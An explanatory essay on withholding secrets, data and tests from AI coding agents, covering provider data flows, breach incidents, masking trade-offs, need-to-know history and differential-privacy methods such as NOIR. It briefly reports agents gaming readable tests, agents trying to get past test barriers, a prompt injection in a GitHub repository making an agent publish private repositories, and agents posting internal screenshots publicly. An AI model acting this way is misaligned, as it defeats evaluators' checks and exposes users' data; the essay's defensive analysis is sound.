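# Withholding context from AI coding agents: methods, protection and cost

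## What is withheld, from whom, and why

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Organisations that build software with such agents often withhold passwords, customer records, client names, part of the source code, the purpose of the project, or the tests used to judge the result. Withholding information can protect the organisation, but it can also leave the agent without something it needs. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much leakage or misuse it prevents, how often it keeps the agent from producing working software, and how much extra human time it takes.

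### How one file read reaches a provider

A language model produces text, some of which requests the use of a tool, for example to open a file, run a command or change a line. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to what the model sees next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as models that act for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness supplies the tools and manages the context, which is all the text a model can see when it produces its next output. The context includes the user's request, standing instructions, the contents of opened files and the output of every command so far. The provider is the company whose servers run the model and therefore receive its context.

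The harness often runs on a developer's laptop while the model runs elsewhere. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness sends the request to OpenAI's servers, and the model answers with a command, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the laptop, appends the full text of the file to its list of messages, and sends the whole list back to OpenAI. It sends the README again with every later request, until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. If the agent had opened a configuration file containing a database password, the harness would have sent the password to OpenAI in the same way, without anyone deciding to send it.

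An agent can also have broad access. Claude Code, for example, works across the whole project folder and, according to Anthropic, can run any command the developer could run.

How long the provider then keeps the text depends on the contract. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard period of 30 days for business customers and five years for consumers who let the company train on their sessions. The harness also keeps an unencrypted transcript on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default. Some businesses can get zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores nothing after the reply. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* lists exceptions for legal duties and misuse, with flagged sessions stored for up to two years. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps data from Claude Fable 5.2 and its other top models for at least 30 days by default, although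 eligible customers can have zero retention for a limited time.

The provider stores all this partly because some misuse shows up only across many sessions and accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that discards each exchange at once cannot detect it. Anthropic offers customers a compromise in which the logs sit in their own cloud account, and Stripe, a payments company, is among the firms that welcomed it. But these rules cover only storage. To answer, the model still has to process the text on servers outside the customer's control.

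### Three reasons to withhold

Outsiders may steal material that reaches a provider, as happened in the incidents of autumn 2026. Researchers often assume a different threat, an honest-but-curious provider that runs the service correctly but reads what it receives and tries to learn from it. In October attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and obtained a key to a shared storage bucket. The key had been issued to Fireworks by one of its customers, Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The bucket held recordings of coding-agent sessions, and some contained credentials that nobody had removed, as the security engineer David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Those credentials gave access to some of Cursor's internal services. On 29 October the attackers used what they found there to plant a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's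 marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and, by Cursor's count, could have reached at most 5,000 users (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The attackers also reached customer data, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

"The provider" is often a chain of companies, some of which the developer may never have heard of. When the programmer Willison (2025) looked through Cursor's published list of subcontractors, he found three cloud hosts, Fireworks for Cursor's own models, and calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini or xAI depending on the user's choice. Material can also reach a provider without passing through the model. According to *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor,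 xAI's coding tool Grok Build uploaded entire repositories to cloud storage, with their full history and any secrets in them, even when users had told it not to open certain files. xAI then disabled the feature.

The agent may also leak the material itself, in the code it writes, in logs, or over the network. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow Labs, a security research group, had found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers had asked their agents for proof that a fix to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts images for code review only through the browser, and the agents work from the command line, so some of them created a public repository and put the screenshots there. At one manufacturer, the screenshots showed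 a utility company's billing records. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code in a test on a Minesweeper game. A company running an open model on its own machines, with no outside provider, would have been just as exposed.

Then there is misuse, where nothing need leave the building. An agent that can read the tests can write code that returns the expected answers and does little else, which is why some experimenters hide the tests. An agent with a powerful password can delete a database. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace how leakage and misuse join up for credentials, in five stages:

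1. Someone puts a reusable key where the model can see it, in a prompt, a source file or a tool's settings.
2. The key spreads into the conversation history, logs, stored memory, generated code and error messages.
3. Something sets off its disclosure or misuse: hostile instructions hidden in a document the agent reads, a malicious tool, or an ordinary mistake.
4. The key's permissions allow the resulting action, which may be a deletion, a publication or a move into another system.
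5. The key goes on working for whoever holds it, outside the session it came from.

Keeping the key out of the context mostly eliminates the first two stages but not the later ones, because an agent that holds no secret can still order a destructive action through a channel it is authorised to use. Kenney and colleagues openly acknowledge this, although they work for a company that sells the remedy.

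### What an organisation can withhold, and how

The three reasons apply unevenly to the things an organisation might hide.

| Withheld item | In a billing project, for instance | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The key to the payments database | All three |
| Data values | Invoice amounts, card numbers | Exposure at the provider, leak by the agent |
| Names | The client, an unreleased product | Exposure at the provider, leak by the agent |
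| Source files | The rules that detect fraud | Exposure at the provider, leak by the agent |
| Requirements | A contract clause that sets a fee | Exposure at the provider |
| Purpose | The code prepares an unannounced launch | Exposure at the provider, leak by the agent |
| Tests | The totals the code ought to produce | Misuse |

Telling a model to keep information secret is different from withholding it, because the model still has the information and may leak it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving a model a secret in its prompt and forbidding it to reveal, encode or hint at it. A second program, trained on examples, then tries to guess the secret from the model's outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were among the models classed as leaky. Christodorescu and colleagues distrust such instructions in general because a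 model obeys them only with some probability. If it refuses improper access 99% of the time, an attacker can target the remaining 1%.

Redaction, masking and abstraction change what the model sees. Redaction deletes a sensitive item. For example, when a user agrees to share a session for product research, Claude Code removes known patterns of keys and tokens before the upload but, according to Anthropic, leaves source code and file contents unchanged. Masking replaces the item with a symbol, such as CLIENT_1, that a program on the organisation's side can swap back. Abstraction replaces the item's name or value with a description of its role and type, such as "a hotel chain".

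An access rule, by contrast, stops the model from opening a file or data source at all, and something outside the model enforces it. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy handles the login to GitHub so that the user's credentials never enter the machine where the agent works. Such a rule works only where it is enforced. Bolin points out that the sandbox Codex puts around its own command-line tool does not cover tools that the user has added from elsewhere.

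### A billing bug, told five ways

The following case is invented. A payment company stores every amount in the smallest unit of its currency, so that 48000 means 480 dollars, and this function works out what a client owes:

```python
DB_KEY = "live-..."
FEES = {"Tanuma Hotels": 0.019}

def invoice_total(client, amount, currency):
    return round(amount / 100 * (1 + FEES[client]), 2)
```

According to a ticket, Tanuma Hotels, with an amount of 48000 in Japanese yen, got an invoice for ¥489.12 when it owed ¥48,912. Dividing by 100 is wrong for the yen because it has no cents.

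A model that receives the full file and ticket can easily find the bug. The two totals differ by a factor of a hundred because the code divides by a hundred, and the yen has no smaller unit. The model can write a fix that covers every such currency and check it against ¥48,912. However, the provider also receives the client's name, its negotiated fee and the key to the database.

Redaction removes the client's name and both amounts from the ticket, leaving only that a client was invoiced for the wrong amount. Nothing left in the ticket shows that the totals differ by a hundred or that a currency is involved, so the model may well try to fix the rounding instead. A strong model might still find the fault, because the function takes a currency and never uses it. Redaction also removes the fee from the code without a way to restore it, so if the model rewrites that line, the fee is lost.

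Masking preserves patterns, so a model that is also given a few other invoices can detect that every wrong one carries CURRENCY_1 and no correct one does. But it cannot identify CURRENCY_1 as the yen, so it cannot determine why the division fails. The natural fix is a special case for CURRENCY_1. Once the company's software swaps the yen back in, Tanuma's invoice comes out right, but clients who pay in Korean won, which also has no cents in use, still get wrong invoices.

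With abstraction, the ticket might read, "a hotel chain, billed in a currency without a smaller unit, received a total about a hundred times too low." That is enough detail to write the general fix, but not to check the exact total. However, whoever wrote that sentence had already found the bug. Abstraction can move the thinking from the model to a person, and studies that count only the model's successes won't measure that person's work.

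An access rule on the file would hide the function that needs repair, so someone first has to move the key and the fees into a separate file. If the agent then cannot open that file or the customer records, it can read the whole function but has no failing invoice to test it on. It cannot know which clients have the problem or what they have in common.

### What to measure, and when withholding pays

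Comparing these outcomes requires four quantities. Task success is usually measured as pass@1, the share of tasks the agent solves on a single attempt, as judged by tests. Ideally these tests are hidden, so the agent cannot read them while it builds the software. Human time covers preparing the version with material withheld, answering the agent's questions and fixing its mistakes. Disclosure is the sensitive material that reaches the model or its provider. Re-identification is guessing a withheld item from what remains visible.

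A model can re-identify masked information that was never disclosed to it. Suppose the masked billing code is near a function that handles a breakfast surcharge and Japanese consumption tax. A good model will guess that CURRENCY_1 is the yen and that CLIENT_1 is a hotel, which will help it write a better fix but also undo part of the protection. A high success rate under masking can therefore be a sign that the model has inferred what was hidden, as well as evidence that it can still do the task.

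The decision itself comes down to a break-even rule. Withholding pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > (s₀ − s₁) × V + T

Here p₀ is the probability of a leak or misuse with full context, p₁ is the probability once the organisation withholds the item, and H is the harm a leak or misuse would cause. The success rates with and without the item are s₀ and s₁, V is the value of a finished task, and T is the cost of the added human time, in the same currency as V and H.

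Suppose, using invented figures, that the billing fix is worth $500, withholding lowers the success rate from 80% to 70%, and someone spends 15 extra minutes at $100 an hour. The right-hand side of the rule is then $50 in lost value plus $25 in time, or $75. If a leak would cost $1 million, withholding is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a leak by more than 75 in a million. If a leak would cost $100,000, the threshold is 750 in a million. The decision therefore depends on differences too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

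The rule treats a failed task as merely worthless, but a fix that looks right and leaves the code broken can do more harm than no fix. It also ignores that the same key may appear in thousands of tasks, so a negligible risk per task adds up, while the work of setting up a proxy is spread across all of them. Finally, s₀ − s₁ can be negative if the agent does better work without the item.

Researchers routinely measure the success rates but rarely measure human time, even though it makes up a third of the cost in the example. In place of p₀ and p₁ they mostly use disclosure or re-identification, which show how much an attacker could learn but not whether anyone will try. Scores from Kenney and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of estimating p₀ and p₁. They rate the threat from a key pasted into a prompt at 25 before their remedy and 4 after it, and the threat from a connection with too many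 permissions at 20 before and 15 after. Each score is an expert judgment of likelihood multiplied by impact, both on a scale of one to five, and Kenney and colleagues warn against reading the scores as probabilities.

Dollar figures for harm are available mainly where a thief has already run up charges. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, relays figures from Google's incident responders on criminals who hijack a company's paid access to AI models. They reported more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations. These figures give a plausible H for one kind of credential, but they come from cases bad enough to need outside help. An organisation has to guess H for a client's name or a negotiated fee.

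## What secret work and software design show about need-to-know

Armies and software firms limited what information people received long before coding agents existed. Under the military's need-to-know rule, a person gets a secret only if their job requires it. Two papers from the 1970s apply similar thinking to computing, one to limit harm and the other to make software easier to change.

### Least privilege

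*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the fewest permissions that will get the job done. Saltzer and Schroeder give need-to-know as an example. They expect the rule to reduce the damage from an accident or error and to leave investigators fewer programs to check after a misuse.

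Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a file that nobody thought about stays closed until someone gives a reason to open it. The argument is that people soon notice a wrong refusal because it stops somebody from working, while a wrong permission can go unnoticed for years.

This argument is weaker for a coding agent. In the redacted version of the billing bug, the model was never refused anything, so it could fix the wrong thing without anyone realising it lacked the amounts. An access rule is better here because the agent at least gets an error when it tries to open the file.

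Least privilege also requires knowing in advance what the job needs. That is realistic for a payroll program that does the same thing every month, but much less so for debugging, where nobody yet knows which file is at fault. Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles "serve best as warnings" and are not absolute rules.

### Hiding design decisions

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) had a different reason to withhold information. He wanted programmers to know less about each other's code so that they could work separately and change their own parts freely.

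Parnas's example is a small program that makes an index. It rotates each line of text so that every word comes first once ("secret work pays" also yields "work pays secret" and "pays secret work"), then prints all the results in alphabetical order. Parnas divides the program into modules, or separately written parts, in two ways. In the conventional division, separate modules read, rotate, sort and print the lines. The modules share tables in memory, so their programmers all need to know how the tables are laid out. In the other division, one module stores the lines, and the rest reach them through a few functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word. These functions, and what callers can rely on them to do, are the module's interface.

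If the team changes how it packs characters into memory, every module has to change in the conventional division, but only one does in Parnas's. He calls his criterion information hiding. It improves the software because nobody can depend on a detail they have never seen. The groups can also start earlier, since they only have to agree on function names and parameters.

The expectation fails if the interface is badly chosen, as happens when a program is divided by processing step and the shared tables become part of the interface. Parnas also found a fault in his better design. It fixed the order in which the rotated lines came out, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. To hide the order, he had to add a function that identifies the original line behind each rotated one, because callers could no longer work that out from the order. Hiding can also slow a program down,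 because every small operation goes through a function call.

Parnas did not measure any of the benefits. He had used the second design successfully in a class project, and he labels his view that it is easier to understand a subjective judgment. But the logic carries over to withholding from agents. The invented billing function could look like this:

```python
def invoice_total(client, amount, currency):
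    return round(to_main_unit(amount, currency) * (1 + fee(client)), 2)
```

An agent can write or check this line without seeing the client's fee or the database key, provided someone has told it that `to_main_unit` leaves 48000 yen as 48000 and turns 48000 cents into 480 dollars. Withholding context then hardly hinders its work. If the bug is inside `to_main_unit` and the agent can't open that function, it may notice that the totals are wrong but can't fix them.

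### What secrecy cost at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the laboratory at Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs. One of its groups used IBM punched-card machines to calculate, among other things, how much energy a design would release. Many of the operators were young soldiers the Army had picked for their engineering ability, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that the group had finished three problems in the nine months before he took over. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, got permission for Feynman to explain the work's purpose to them in a lecture. The group then did nine problems in three months.

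*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021), a later history by a Los Alamos physicist, broadly supports these figures. It gives less than one problem a month before the lecture and 12 in the four months from April to July 1945, or three a month, the same as Feynman's later rate.

The cause is less clear, because the methods changed too. According to Archer, a major part of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, each using machines that the others had left idle. That could at most triple the output, which leaves a further factor of about three in Feynman's figures unexplained. Faster multiplying machines had been in use since November 1944, and Feynman had replaced a distracted supervisor in January. Neither change fits the timing well, since the group completed nothing in March and Archer dates the lecture to "probably" April. The approaching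 bomb test in July fits better, as does Feynman's promotion to acting group leader in April.

Running problems in parallel isn't necessarily a rival explanation, however, because Archer credits the operators with finding ways to speed up the work once they knew its purpose. One trick Feynman describes depended on understanding the calculation. A wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, then their neighbours. When the operators found an error, they ran a small deck of about ten cards around it. The small deck moved faster than the full deck of 50 and caught up with it, so they no longer had to go back and redo the work.

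The lecture also raised morale. Feynman remembers the operators saying, "We're fighting a war!" A language model has no obvious counterpart to morale, though it could well make use of knowing that a higher pressure meant more energy. Feynman's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from morale and how much from the information.

Another of his stories is more relevant to models because it is mostly about information. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were learning to separate the explosive form of uranium without knowing how a bomb worked. Their measurements kept coming out wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè went there over the Army's objections. He saw them wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they meant to handle the purified material the same way. The Army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, but it didn't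 know that in water, which slows neutrons, a hundredth of that amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

When Feynman went to explain the danger, a colonel wanted him to give the safety rules without the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could obey the rules without understanding them, and the colonel relented. The plant's engineers then learned to do the calculations and redesigned the plant. The officers who had decided what the workers needed to know had not understood the hazard, and a manager who decides which files an agent needs can make the same mistake.

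The benefit of the secrecy is harder to measure. Klaus Fuchs, who carried secrets out of Los Alamos, was a physicist working on the bomb, so withholding information from the machine operators could not have stopped him. It may have prevented other leaks, but nobody can count them.

### Intelligence that nobody shared

In 2004, the 9/11 Commission, the US inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, reported on much graver harm from withholding information. By early 2000, the CIA had learned that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have them put on a watchlist until August 2001. The commission put much of the blame on incentives, since officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to move from need-to-know to a culture of "need-to-share". An inquiry into a disaster will find the places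 where sharing would have helped, but it has no comparable list of the leaks that secrecy prevented. Still, the incentive problem is easy to recognise in a company where the security team is responsible for leaks but someone else is responsible for late software.

In the same year JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a way to weigh both sides in its report *Horizontal Integration*. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), the report would have priced access in tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier access would have required more tokens, and staff might have received a new allowance each year. In terms of the break-even rule, the token price estimates the expected harm, and the employee, who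 knows the work, judges whether the document is worth that price. Researchers who later developed such schemes found it difficult to assign a cost to every task, and wondered whether people would use up their allowance just before it expired.

### Clean rooms and the chardet dispute

In clean-room development, a company withholds a rival's program from its own programmers, so that it can later show that they did not copy it. The process has three steps:

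1. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does.
2. The company gives a second team the specification but none of the original code.
3. The second team, which has never read the original source, builds a new program from the specification alone.

In the best-known case, Compaq used two such teams in 1982 to clone the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). In a later case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a US court held that a clean-room rewrite did not infringe copyright. The court compared the two programs only after setting aside the parts dictated by efficiency or outside constraints (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026, *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*).

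Compaq's clone is good evidence that skilled people can clone a program without seeing its source code if someone has written down what the program must do. But writing that description took a separate team. Willison estimates that the whole process takes weeks or months of work, and says that coding agents can now do a version of it in hours.

That speed led to a dispute in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. *The Chardet Controversy* (Meeker) describes it as a tool that much Python software relies on. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to carry the same licence. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) explains that this had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard, the maintainer since 2012, used Claude to make version 7.0.0, which he called a ground-up rewrite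 and released under the much more permissive MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for this to be a clean room and had no right to change the licence.

Blanchard agreed that the people who wrote the replacement had not been separated from those who knew the original. He argued that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that he could show independence by measurement. JPlag, a plagiarism detector, found at most 1.29% similarity between the rewrite and the previous release, while other releases scored around 80% to 93%. He also said that he had started in an empty repository without the old source and had told Claude to base nothing on LGPL code. Ronacher (2026), a programmer who admits to having long wanted a different licence for chardet, says the only inputs were the programming interface and the test suite. However, Willison found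 in the published plan for the rewrite that Claude had looked at one file from the old code, a list of character sets and their properties.

Later that month Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to stay under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material that survived from the old versions.

Moumoula and colleagues tested whether a low similarity score like Blanchard's shows that an agent never saw the original code. They had agents rewrite six open-source Python projects with access to the original source, which a clean room would forbid. Of 54 ground-up rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag and six scored below 5%, so a low score is weak evidence that the agent never saw the original. Scores also depend partly on chance. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, three identical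 runs fell on both sides of the 25% line. The researchers then looked for subtler traces, such as outside libraries and distinctive constants kept from the original, but programs they had written themselves without the original at hand often shared just as many.

If the finished code can't settle the matter, the evidence has to come from the process, through an access rule that keeps the source from the agent and a record of what the agent opened. Blanchard's published plan revealed the one old file. But no such record covers what the model learned in training.

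### Can a model be a clean team?

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) explains that, under the traditional standard, the builders must not be "spoiled" by prior familiarity with the product. A model that trained on the original therefore cannot be a clean team. Claude very probably trained on chardet, though Willison notes that outsiders can't confirm it. Courts may decide that copyright law requires less than the traditional standard.

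*Blameless Users* defines clean-room protection without requiring physical separation. Let β be the probability that the same user, working with a model never trained on the protected work, would still produce something substantially similar to it. The real model gives clean-room protection if the probability of copying stays below a limit, κ, that depends on β. This definition is precise, but checking it directly would require training a second model without the protected work, which few people would do for a Python library.

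In *RecreationWorld* (2026), agents rebuilt existing applications, mostly with the source hidden. To check for copying from memory, the researchers counted lines identical to the original. The overlap was small for all four models they checked, so large-scale copying from memory is unlikely to explain the agents' scores. The count misses code that a model remembers but rewrites with new names or a different structure. Some agents also tried to get past the barriers around the test.

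Likewise, keeping a file out of the context hides it only if the model didn't already learn it in training. A model usually won't have learned a company's unpublished billing rules, but it often will have learned code the company took from a public repository. For the same reason, chardet is poor evidence that agents can do without the source. According to Blanchard's release notes, the new version is faster and more accurate than the old one, but the model that wrote it may have remembered much of the original.

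### Need-to-know for agents

Recent work on agents raises the same problem of knowing what a job needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once, while an agent gets a new job with each request. To comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, an agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but by then the context may contain hostile text from the page. Clearing the context is secure but discards what the agent has learned.

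Broad permissions avoid this problem but make an agent easier to misuse. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. One common type of GitHub access token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools. A narrower token would have prevented the attack, but it would also have blocked the next job if that involved fixing code. Asking the user for permission each time may not help much either, since users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its requests.

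The proposal adapts JASON's pricing. An agent starts with few permissions and borrows more for a limited time, at a price it can see while planning. In an illustrative weighting, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. If a session has involved k of these three, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − k/3), which is 1.5 after one and 3 after two. The system refuses the third. Returning a permission does not reset the count, because whatever the agent read is still in its context.

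JASON could rely on employees to save their tokens, but the prospect of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so something outside the model has to enforce the budget. An agent can, though, compare prices before every action without getting tired. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether agents would use the prices sensibly. They cite an experiment in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

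*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies need-to-know to the information itself. In its design, AgentSandbox, one agent keeps the user's personal profile and never deals with outside services. A filter passes only the necessary facts to a temporary agent created for each job. The filter adjusts its rules by trial and error to balance success at the task against privacy. Zhang and colleagues report that the system remained highly useful and substantially reduced privacy risks. The necessary facts are fairly easy to list in their main example, booking a trip, but harder to list when an agent is debugging unfamiliar code.

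A temporary agent also differs from the people in the older cases because it can lose everything it learned on the job. An experimenter can therefore give the same task to fresh copies of one model and tell only half of them what the task is for. Feynman could not run a similar comparison with his operators, because he could not make them forget the lecture and then time them again.

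## Methods that come with a mathematical guarantee

A mathematical guarantee limits what any attacker can learn, including by methods not yet invented, if the proof's assumptions hold. Experimenters can measure how often a secret leaks only under the attacks they try. Replacing a client's name with a symbol gives no such guarantee. For code, the guarantees mostly come from differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single item has much effect on what an observer sees. Researchers have applied it to the prompts that developers send to a model and to the private code that companies train models on.

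### What epsilon means

Take a set of training examples D and a second set D′ that differs from it in one example. Let M be a training procedure that uses random noise, and let O be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

ε (epsilon), called the privacy budget, limits how much one example can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit.

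Suppose the payment company from the billing example trains a model on its own code, and one snippet contains a password. A model trained without that snippet might still print the password by luck, say one time in a million. With ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, including the snippet can raise that chance to at most about 65 in a million, because e⁴ is about 55 and δ adds another 10 in a million. A negotiated fee of 1.9% is much easier to guess. If a model that never saw the fee would print it 1% of the time, the limit is about 55% at ε = 4 and 1.1% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 10 the formula gives a figure far above 100%, so it sets no meaningful limit.

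The protection carries over to anything the company later makes from the trained model, as long as it doesn't use the private code again. But the guarantee applies only to individual training examples. If the same password appears in 100 snippets, a nominal budget of ε = 4 becomes 400 for that password, which makes the guarantee worthless.

### How NOIR hides a prompt

Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *NOIR*, try to hide both the prompt and the generated code from the provider. Their method needs an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers called attention blocks. NOIR splits the stack. The client, which is the organisation with something to hide, keeps the first block and the last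 four, and the provider runs the rest. It works like this:

1. The client makes a protected vocabulary by randomising the embedding of every token once. For each number in an embedding, it either keeps the value or swaps in the value from another token, with similar values more likely.
2. The client shuffles the index numbers that identify tokens and keeps the new order secret. A provider that works out the index for "function" and looks it up in the public list will find an unrelated word, such as "jump".
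3. The client fine-tunes its own blocks on examples of prompts and code, because after the randomisation they no longer fit the provider's part. The two sides exchange embeddings and correction signals during this training, but no text.
4. To use the model, the client runs a prompt through its first block, the encoder, and sends the resulting embeddings to the provider.
5. The provider runs them through the middle blocks and returns the output.
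6. The client's last blocks, the decoder, turn that output into code.

Earlier methods drew fresh noise for every prompt or replaced some tokens with others. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, none of the code they produced worked, even with ε above 5,000. A function with a wrong variable name usually fails, although a reader can often understand a sentence with a wrong word. NOIR adds its noise only once, so a token has the same protected embedding in every prompt and the client's blocks can learn to work with that embedding.

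The threat model is an honest-but-curious provider, assumed to have no help from the client's employees and no way to run its own text through the client's encoder. The researchers tried to rebuild prompts from the embeddings and from the correction signals, fed the embeddings to the original public decoder, and matched frequent patterns against public data. They counted an attack as successful if the result overlapped enough with the original prompt to give its gist.

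Splitting the model gave little protection by itself. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama and no noise, the attacks recovered the gist of 96% of prompts that contained no test cases, and of 99% of the generated code. With the protected vocabulary and shuffled tokenizer at ε = 1, the attacks recovered the gist of only about 7% of those prompts and failed on the code.

### What NOIR costs

NOIR's best scores come from a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), by the model's developers, gives its scores without protection. MBPP and HumanEval contain short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench contains harder ones that use software libraries.

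| Benchmark | pass@1 unprotected | pass@1 with NOIR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 90.2 | 83.6 | −6.6 |
| HumanEval | 92.7 | 85.4 | −7.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 49.6 | 47.2 | −2.4 |

These are separate evaluations, so the differences are approximate. On HumanEval, the seven-point loss doubles the share of failed tasks, from 7.3% to 14.6%.

The result also depends on how much fine-tuning the client does. With a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, and ε = 13, the MBPP score was 42% below the unprotected score after fine-tuning on 18,000 examples, but only 13% below after 376,000. The estimated cost of renting a machine for the training rose from $152 to $2,394. In use, NOIR was about 6% slower than an unsplit model when both machines were in the same cloud region, and a client farther away would wait longer.

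### How much of NOIR's protection is proven

NOIR's ε applies to tokens instead of training examples. It limits how well the provider can tell from one protected embedding which token the client started with. If the vocabulary has V tokens and all are equally likely beforehand, the provider's chance of guessing correctly is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + V − 1)

For a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, typical of recent models, that is about 0.002% at ε = 1, 5% at ε = 9, 75% at ε = 13 and practically 100% at ε = 27. Nguyen and colleagues get their good scores at ε = 13 and above. With CodeLlama, lowering ε from 13 to 1 cut pass@1 on MBPP from 41.7 to 32.2. The method therefore guarantees almost nothing at the settings that produce good code, and a strong guarantee makes the code noticeably worse.

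The paper also gives a limit for whole prompts, but its proof doesn't support it. The stated limit is that, at ε = 13, the chance of recovering at least a fifth of a 200-token prompt is below one in ten billion. The proof calculates the probability that 40 particular tokens are right and the other 160 wrong, then treats it as a limit on the probability that any 40 or more are right. A provider that could guess each token with 75% probability would recover about 150 of the 200.

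The 75% is an upper limit, and the attacks the researchers tried fell far below it, so a provider may not be able to do this. But at these settings, the evidence for NOIR is that those attacks failed, and a method without a guarantee could offer the same kind of evidence.

An attacker could also exploit patterns across prompts. A cipher that always replaces a letter with the same symbol is easy to break by counting symbols, and NOIR's protected vocabulary is similarly fixed. The encoder makes counting harder by mixing in information about a token's position and neighbours, so the same word produces different numbers in different places. In a pilot attack on the 32-billion-parameter model at ε = 27, the researchers recovered only a few words, such as "Python" and "write", from the standard instructions at the start of each prompt. Adding a random prefix of up to eight characters prevented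 even this recovery, but a prefix of 20 characters noticeably worsened the model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider that adapts its own part of the model to the noise might recover more.

### Training on private code

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on their own code to teach it their libraries and conventions. The model may later repeat parts of that code to anyone who uses it. The usual way to prevent this with a guarantee is to train with DP-SGD. This method computes the adjustment that each example would make to the model, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the average. The trainer tracks the accumulated privacy loss, which gives the final ε.

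In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six models on 25 Python repositories newer than the models, both without noise and with noise at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. To test memorisation, they gave each model the first half of each of 3,000 training snippets and checked whether any of five attempts reproduced the second half exactly or nearly. They excluded snippets that a model could complete before fine-tuning.

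Even at ε = 10, memorisation of licence texts fell by about 70% and memorisation of import statements almost disappeared. Memorisation of control flow, the conditions and loops that often contain a company's business rules, fell by only about 20%. A company with secret fraud rules would care much more about protecting its control flow than its licence texts.

Catal and colleagues found no significant change in correctness on HumanEval or on 45 problems taken from the training repositories. But their statistical test could easily have missed a change, because with only six models the result can be significant only if all six scores move in the same direction.

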